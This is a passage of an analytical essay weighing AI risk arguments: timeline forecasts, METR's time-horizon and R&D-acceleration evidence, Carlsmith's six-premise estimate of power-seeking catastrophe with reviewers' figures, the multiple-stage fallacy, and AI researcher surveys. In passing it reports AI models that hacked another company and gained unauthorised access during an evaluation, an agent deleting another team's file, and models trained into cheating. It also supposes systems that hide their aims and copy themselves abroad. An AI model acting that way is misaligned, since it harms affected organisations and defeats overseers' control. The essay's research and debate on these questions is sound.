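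The November revision was the largest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their methods put the median date for a superhuman AI researcher anywhere from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Those methods aren't independent, since most of them extend the same recent burst of progress, much of it at one company. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, with only eight parameters, gave a much later date in February. According to METR's *Notes*, it put 99% automation of AI research at about 2032. (METR is a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do.)

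Forecasts that move by a year or more within three months deserve wide error bars, but forecasters who expected slower progress have been less accurate lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. That is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously, though none of those predictions tested whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research.

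### The evidence from Anthropic

The November revision relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

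Lifland and colleagues used METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. This speed-up is five months ahead of the original scenario. It is a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because employees still have to wait for experiments. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

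Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it. The assessment is still better evidence about research speed than a coding test, because it concerns a real organisation's progress.

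It led Davidson to expect the full automation of AI research much sooner, because AI was better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. It made him only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards. Research had already become about twice as fast without a matching acceleration in computing power, which rules out the strictest view of the chip bottleneck. But a shortage of chips could still slow research later. Some new methods may also work only at a scale of training that no company has reached, in which case even cleverer researchers would need to wait for bigger computers.

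Even without an intelligence explosion, he thinks full automation would make progress two to three times as fast, so a decade of advances would take three to five years. He doubts society could handle that pace. If he's right, ruling out an intelligence explosion would remove the most extreme scenario but leave a good deal of the danger.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and that its supporters haven't provided enough evidence for it. Self-improvement would have to keep accelerating until machines were far more intelligent than people. But good ideas become harder to find, a process can only go as fast as its slowest essential step, and chips and electricity run into physical limits.

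His best-known example comes from the chip industry. By the mid-2010s, doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about 20 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 16% more research effort than the last (18^(1/20) ≈ 1.16). If every doubling of density had also doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated rapidly.

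Thorstad answers this well by pointing out that doubling computing power doesn't double intelligence. In computer chess, for example, each doubling adds a roughly constant number of rating points. If a doubling improved research ability by only 10% while the work became 16% harder, progress would slow down.

So Thorstad and his opponents need to know how much extra research a given technical improvement produces. The 2026 evidence goes against Thorstad. Davidson says a moderate rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, recently led to a large rise in useful research labour. But this evidence covers one short period, when the supply of chips was also growing. An explosion would need similar returns many times in a row, without help from that growth. Thorstad's doubts about a runaway process remain reasonable, though diminishing returns offer protection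 only if they set in before the systems become dangerous.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, rather than to a new species or an autonomous superintelligence. The word misled some readers, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

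They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and slowly reorganising work around those products. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and trained people to work in them. A hospital with a perfect diagnostic model would likewise have to connect it to patient records, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade doctors to use it.

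Their approach to safety assumes that organisations can control AI, if they adopt it gradually, with methods engineers already use, such as giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and shutting it down when it crosses a limit. Society can also protect the targets of attacks directly. Email providers, for example, can filter fraudulent messages even if some language models are willing to write them. These defences address the premises about access and correction, so they could prevent a catastrophe even if some models were misaligned.

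But an AI company can use a new model to help develop the next one the day it is ready, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it or for a hospital board or regulator to approve it. A dangerous system could therefore emerge from a few laboratories while most of the economy was still using older software. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that such a system would still need access to the outside world to do much harm. Defenders could try to control that access, although the OpenAI models that hacked another company in July show that AI can sometimes obtain access nobody has given it.

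Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan concede more to those who expect rapid change in their 2026 restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress towards it to give people an early warning. They say that adapting to AI will require dramatic institutional change, and that slowing the pace can provide valuable time. They also criticise people who would use regulation and professional rules simply to keep everything as it is.

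Kapoor and colleagues still don't believe that a superintelligence would remove every obstacle, though they find that both AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics assume it would. AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trial could take years. They would rather ask how to test drugs faster than treat that delay as permanent. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results.

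Kapoor and colleagues want alignment to be only one of several defences, and they consider resilience, the ability of society to absorb attacks and failures, the most neglected. Resilience would help against both a misaligned model and an obedient one used by a terrorist. But building it requires organisational changes, for example to strengthen a power grid or reform a public health agency, and they expect such changes to be slow. If AI research speeds up as much as Lifland and colleagues predict, the defences may not be ready in time. This is a reason to start early, as Kapoor and colleagues want to do.

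### Newport's narrower hazard

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the warnings describe the hazard too broadly. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. He says OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents.

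Newport believes that Hubinger's warning really concerns a small group of agents like those behind the summer's hacking incidents. These agents have hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed and few limits on what they may do, and they run unsupervised for long periods, sometimes days. His solution is to stop building them. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop with almost no effect on their projected revenue, because customers mostly want other things.

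Newport's argument is a useful correction to the idea that AI in general is becoming uncontrollable. If he is right, companies choose the dangerous kind of deployment and could reverse that choice without giving up their main products. Many of the people he criticises would welcome that. He and Soares disagree about whether superintelligence is near, but they could both support banning the same experiments.

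It is hard to decide where to draw the line. Evaluators remove a model's safeguards partly to learn what it could do for an attacker, and OpenAI's July break-in happened during an evaluation. Without such tests, companies would know less about their own models, so better isolation may be the wiser remedy. Agents without hacking tools can also do damage, as when one deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's tests.

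A ban on hacking agents also wouldn't stop the feedback loop. Agents that do AI research need to work for long periods with some independence, but they can do this with their safeguards in place and without hacking tools. Companies have a strong reason to keep using these agents if AI already makes research 1.7 times as fast. Newport wouldn't consider this a failure of his plan, because he doubts that such agents can become superintelligent. He thinks language models are more limited and uneven than the companies' announcements suggest. His proposal would reduce the risk of another break-in, but it reassures people about superintelligence only if they already share his doubt.

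### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measurement in this debate is METR's "time horizon", which expresses an AI system's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve to their results. The curve has roughly this form:

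chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the time horizon, and k determines how sharply success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is 27 hours and k is 1, the agent has a 75% chance on a nine-hour task and a 25% chance on an 81-hour task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon of 27 hours refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't mean that AI can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it timed were new to them, like freelancers on their first day. An employee who already knew the project might need much less time.

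In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The harder tasks may explain the difference from 3.6 months. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, by November 2027.

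The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Even an error that large would shift a forecast by only about four months, because horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in that time at the current pace.

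Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as difficult for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons could therefore exaggerate how fast the earlier models improved, but above 30 minutes, equal multiples of task length added roughly equal difficulty.

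*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how easily a single figure can mislead. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's old tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. In November, METR measured a horizon of 27 hours, close to her January forecast, though it used different tasks.

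Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizon estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as on Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real tasks would lag the estimates by only about 18 months, assuming the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. But Naam also found that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, full automation could be many years away.

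AI models also did badly in METR's own tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by reward is harder to apply to work like this, because it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was good.

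### More code, but not as much more software

The normal-technology side can point out that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time needed for a release, AI makes it eight times as fast, and everything else stays the same. Releases then rise by 54%. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, they would rise by only 67%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix the parts that don't fit together.

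Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argued that this meant coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, though others at METR disagreed. One reader suggested instead that easier coding lets people try more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. METR had also found that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed one benchmark's automatic tests.

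Lifland and colleagues can accept all of this. Their forecast depends on a few AI developers making faster progress on their next models, not on ordinary companies releasing more software or customers wanting it. Those developers have more computing power, more skilled staff and a stronger incentive to reorganise their work than almost anyone else. They think a slow response in the rest of the economy is weak evidence about the loop, and that it may even mean society is unprepared when the loop closes.

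Narayanan and Kapoor can also accept METR's time horizons. They expect rapid gains on tasks with checkable answers, but such gains don't show how well AI chooses a research question or how soon a hospital will trust it. Strong evidence that open-ended research is also speeding up would challenge their view. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to providing that so far, so it matters a great deal that outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it.

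Both groups could learn more from repeated tests of whether AI can choose and complete a worthwhile research project, and from company records of how much progress each unit of computing power produces. If agents keep failing these tests while their coding improves, the need for human judgement will limit the speed of the loop. If they start to pass, the supply of chips will limit it instead, and institutions outside the laboratories will have little time to prepare.

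## Estimates built up from premises

An estimate of the risk depends on more than when powerful AI arrives. A forecaster can show the other parts by writing the argument as a chain of premises, giving each one a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplying the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation that employed him. A dozen reviewers then gave their own figures, so readers can see where people who reach very different answers start to disagree.

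### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to predict what gaining power would let them do. The outcome in question is an existential catastrophe by 2070, caused by such systems seeking power that nobody intended them to have.

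| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
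| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith called his figures unstable, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Using low figures for every premise gave a result of about 1%, and using high figures gave about 40%.

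Someone who already accepts the first two premises should leave out the 65% and the 80%. The rest gives

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099,

or about 10%, twice the full total. That is the more useful figure now, because companies compete to sell AI agents, and OpenAI's Astra can already carry out cyberattacks on its own. Early arrival probably makes the third premise more likely as well. Carlsmith's 40% allowed for the progress that alignment researchers might make in 50 years, and they will have had far less time if such systems exist by 2030.

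### Where haste comes in

Carlsmith has no separate premise about a race. Hasty deployment affects his third and fourth premises, which depend on what developers find attractive and what they then do. He starts with a reason for optimism. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would stop flying, and there would be few crashes. By the same reasoning, a dangerous AI system would stay in the laboratory.

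Carlsmith gives two main reasons why it might not. Developers may wrongly believe the system is safe, because their tests are poor or because it has deceived them. Or they may suspect it isn't safe and deploy it anyway, for profit or to keep up with a competitor. Competition can make both more likely, as in the race models, and so can having more developers. But Carlsmith doesn't treat a race to the bottom as inevitable. Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, but regulation and the threat of lawsuits keep most of them from skipping safety trials.

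The chain of premises gives a rough idea of how much caution could reduce the risk. If slower and more careful deployment halved the probabilities of the third and fourth premises, to 20% and 32.5%, Carlsmith's total would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%.

Carlsmith became more worried, and by May 2022 he put the total above 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no end date, so this isn't a direct update of the estimate for 2070. He also wrote that race dynamics could lead any company, including Anthropic, his new employer, into catastrophically dangerous development.

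### Where the reviewers disagree

The twelve reviewers' estimates ran from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%. The lowest came from David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts an intelligence explosion, and the highest from Nate Soares. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives their median answers. The table also includes two reviewers whose estimates were nearer the middle, Eli Lifland and the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel.

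| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
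| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | Over 77% |

Thorstad and Soares hardly disagree about whether such systems will be feasible by 2070, but multiplying each one's figures for all six premises gives results that differ by a factor of about three million. Most of that difference comes from the third premise, where Soares's figure is 900 times Thorstad's, and the fifth, where it is 190 times Thorstad's. The other four premises together contribute a factor of 18.

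On the third premise, Thorstad wanted a better positive argument that systems with many different goals would seek power. Some researchers have tried to prove this mathematically, and Thorstad raises five challenges to their theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Soares expected alignment to be hard, and he also expected people to handle it so badly that they would fail even if it weren't very hard.

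Given the evidence since then, one chance in a thousand looks too low, because training has given models unintended habits such as cheating and siding with the grader. An estimate of 90% also looks too high, since there is still little evidence that models seek power for themselves, and developers have reduced several kinds of misbehaviour.

The fifth premise depends on what people would do after a disaster that cost a trillion dollars, roughly the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares doubts that such a disaster would happen, because he thinks few systems would be powerful enough to do that much damage but too weak to kill everyone. He also doubts that people would learn from one. He points out that COVID cost about $10 trillion and governments still hadn't banned the research that makes viruses more dangerous.

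Carlsmith found the COVID example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had provoked a strong reaction. If an AI tried to kill everyone with a biological weapon and killed 50 million, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. The two precedents differ in how clearly people could blame the technology. Everyone knew that a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl. If nobody could show that an AI had caused a disaster, or if its makers could blame a careless customer, the reaction might be more like the one to COVID.

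The superforecasters gave the sixth premise 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to them here because he thinks the question is largely ethical. Someone who expects AI systems to build a good future without human control can accept the first five premises and reject the sixth. Using his figure would have raised the product of the superforecasters' six estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%, so ethics explains only a small part of their disagreement with him.

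Another reader, Rohin Shah, assigned his own probabilities to the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, and later thought 4% was more accurate, according to the Alignment Newsletter. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but considered the difference tiny compared with the uncertainty in both estimates.

### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares argued that Carlsmith's method produces low numbers whatever the subject. People like to appear reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying n such probabilities gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% falls between them.

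Eliezer Yudkowsky named this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, as van Gelder (2016) explains in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, as Yudkowsky's *Multiple stage fallacy* calculates, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

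Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance. The error was to keep the probability at 50% for each of the later stages, because a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought. If Silver had given the last two stages a combined probability of 75%, his original estimate would have been 4.7%. In a passage that jefftk quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this find it hard to change their minds enough about something they have only imagined.

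The premises of the AI argument can depend on a shared cause in the same way. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures: researchers don't solve alignment, companies deploy the systems anyway, and governments don't correct the mistake. Suppose also that society is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at managing new technology. Each failure has a 20% chance in a competent society and an 80% chance in an incompetent one, so each has a 50% chance overall.

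| | First failure | Second, given the first | Third, given the first two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the shared cause | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Allowing for it | 50% | 68% | 76% | 26% |

The first failure is evidence of incompetence, so it raises the probability that society is incompetent from 50% to 80%. The chance of the second failure is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. After two failures society is almost certainly incompetent, and the third failure is even more likely. Multiplying is valid in both rows, but only the second row uses the right numbers.

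Carlsmith did give conditional probabilities, so he didn't make the simple version of the mistake, but he may still have raised the later probabilities too little. He told Soares that he was thinking of revising the fifth premise, because a world that allows a trillion dollars of damage may also allow much worse. If the fourth and fifth premises had probabilities of 80% and 60%, his total would be 9.5%.

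Correlation between premises can also lower an estimate. If a trillion-dollar disaster frightened governments into acting, the fourth premise would make the fifth less likely. A forecaster who multiplied the unconditional probabilities would then overestimate the risk. Shared causes such as incompetence favour Soares's argument, but a strong reaction to early disasters would count against it.

Carlsmith also tried a shorter chain of three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test, since he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. The superforecasters' estimates are a better one. Multiplying their median for each premise gives 0.2%, but their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%, five times as high. Part of that gap may arise because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' own products. Even if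 the multiple-stage fallacy caused the whole gap, a factor of five would be far too small to explain why Soares's estimate is at least 77 times theirs.

### Missing routes and vivid stories

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, so Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound. For example, a system might escape during training even if no one had found it attractive to deploy. He called this "unintentional deployment", and the July break-in by OpenAI's models was something similar on a small scale. He would have added only a percentage point or two for all such cases of power-seeking. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which people misuse an obedient AI.

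Soares thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has a 22.5% chance of survival. These aren't his own estimates. He used them to show that the same cautious-looking numbers can produce a high risk when they are multiplied to get the chance of survival instead of the chance of catastrophe.

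Carlsmith replied that humanity doesn't strictly need all three to survive. It might survive with only ten years to prepare, or the problem might be easy enough for a mediocre group of researchers to solve. His objection is that the argument leaves out some routes to survival, and it is as fair as the earlier complaint about missing routes.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding routes to catastrophe can inflate the total estimate, because small overestimates for each route add up when any one route is enough. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a 5% chance. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the true figure for each route were 1%, the total would be under 10%. When every step is necessary, small underestimates multiply instead and make the total too low.

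Carlsmith's estimate might also be too high, because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. For example, "AI takes over" may seem far-fetched, while "a company under pressure from a rival releases a system that has learned to hide its aims, and the system copies itself abroad" sounds plausible, even though the second story is only one way the first could come true.

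Van Gelder mentions the related claim that people fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. A burglar with a 90% chance of opening each of ten locks will open all ten only 35% of the time, less often than most people would guess. Van Gelder suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain why people don't multiply. In real life, a burglar who has opened nine locks is probably good at opening locks, so not multiplying may often work well.

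Writing out the premises protects forecasters from being swayed by a vivid story, because they have to consider how likely each part is. Carlsmith worried that his own picture seemed like "a very specific way things could go", and wrote that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also told Soares that some claims really are long conjunctions. For example, the chance that someone will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery, should be tiny, and it would be silly to call that estimate a fallacy.

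No rule about the number of steps can settle this. A good chain has a separate premise wherever informed people have separate doubts, and it makes shared causes explicit. Carlsmith's chain separates the doubts fairly well but handles shared causes less well, because society's competence affects at least the third, fourth and fifth premises but isn't a premise itself.

### Are these numbers fit for policy?

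Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, have a more basic objection. They don't mind researchers making such estimates, but think governments shouldn't use them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider the ways a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic and find that none of them works for this risk.

Extinction caused by AI has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases like the accident records a car insurer uses. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Data on present harms don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend line through deaths from AI so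 far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would reflect today's technology, while the worry is about future technology.

A theory can sometimes let people estimate a risk without past cases to count. No large asteroid has struck the Earth in recorded history, but scientists can estimate the risk from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of how much dust a large one would throw up. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no such theory for AI. Carlsmith's chain doesn't supply one, since it combines six judgements into an estimate that can't be more reliable than they are.

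Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record is not enough to trust a forecaster on rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of telling from their scores which is better. A forecaster could therefore overstate remote dangers ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

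Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it and then work among others who agree. Carlsmith also admits that the people he talks to most about the risk are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons the estimates could be too low, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

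The reviewers' figures support much of this. Informed people read the same report and gave answers that differed by a factor of millions, so a minister who quoted any one of them as "the risk" would mislead the public. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but that objection is weaker against a chain of premises, because people can check whether capable agents exist, whether companies want to build them, and whether any have sought power in unintended ways. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting precisely defined milestones, and the early premises could serve as milestones.

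A reader of their essay added that it is hard to say what a probability of catastrophe assumes about efforts to prevent it. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on policy, so scientists can estimate the risk before anyone decides whether to act. AI exists only because people build it, and making it controllable is part of making a good product, so there is no clear "do nothing" case to measure against. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises already include a guess about how well society will respond, and that guess could prove wrong if a government relaxed because the total was only 5%.

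The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid estimating the risk by refusing to name a number. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that probabilities for such events can be useful in policy, although she works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and so has an interest in that conclusion. Carlsmith's version of this reply is that people who try to influence the future are betting on what it will be like, whether or not they write down a forecast.

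Suppose a safety rule would cost $20 billion and cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. Suppose also that the government values the catastrophe at $100 trillion, about a year of the world's output. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, the expected benefit is

p × 0.1 × $100 trillion = p × $10 trillion,

which exceeds the cost when p is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it has never discussed a probability. Ten of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave estimates above 0.2%, so they could agree on this rule while disagreeing enormously about the risk. A rule with the same effect that cost $2 trillion would need a risk above 20%, and only three of the twelve went that high.

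Estimates this rough can therefore justify cheap precautions, but they can't establish whether very expensive ones are worthwhile. The calculation also needs a limit on how bad the catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if extinction counts as almost infinitely bad, because it prevents all future lives, then even a minute probability would justify any sacrifice. They also want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The $20 billion rule might fail that test even when its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

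Governments can also plan without settling on one estimate of the risk. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends using other tools for handling uncertainty as well. For instance, a government could look for policies that would work tolerably well whether the risk was 0.1% or 30%.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification applies to their own prediction as much as to Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

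## What surveys of AI researchers found

Carlsmith's dozen reviewers can't show what AI researchers in general believe. The best-known survey of the field is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Her team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR) and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, about 18,500 of which worked. In October 2023, 2,778 people answered, or 15% of those with working addresses. It was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the full results in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

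In answer to one question, researchers estimated how likely it was that future progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The mean answer, 16.2%, is about three times the median of 5% because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found in the raw data that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. The lower half of respondents answered 5% or less and so add at most 2.5 points to the mean, which means the upper half must have averaged at least 27%. The twentieth of respondents with the highest answers, all 70% or more, add at least 3.5 points.

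In January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The headlines overstated the answers, because the question also covered disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace lists this combination of outcomes as a weakness. Nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, though she sees some evidence that it was a small part.

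### Four versions of the question

Each respondent answered one of three versions of the extinction question, assigned at random. Everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the averages.

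| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

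The range of 38% to 51% in the paper's summary comes from the last column, which shows, for each question, the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more.

The median answer to the second version was twice as high as the median for the first, and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. The second version should have produced lower answers, because it asked only about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, while the first included that and other causes, such as misuse. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent. But a gap of that size would rarely arise by chance in groups this large, and a similar one appeared in 2022. Loss of control may have seemed more likely because it is a more specific scenario than "AI advances".

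Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference to respondents' answers. They either expected nearly all the danger within a century or paid little attention to the deadline.

The broader question had the lowest mean, even though it asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which ought to raise the risk. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and giving some of it to the good outcomes probably left less for the worst. Changing the wording can therefore double the mean, though the median stayed at 5% in three of the four versions.

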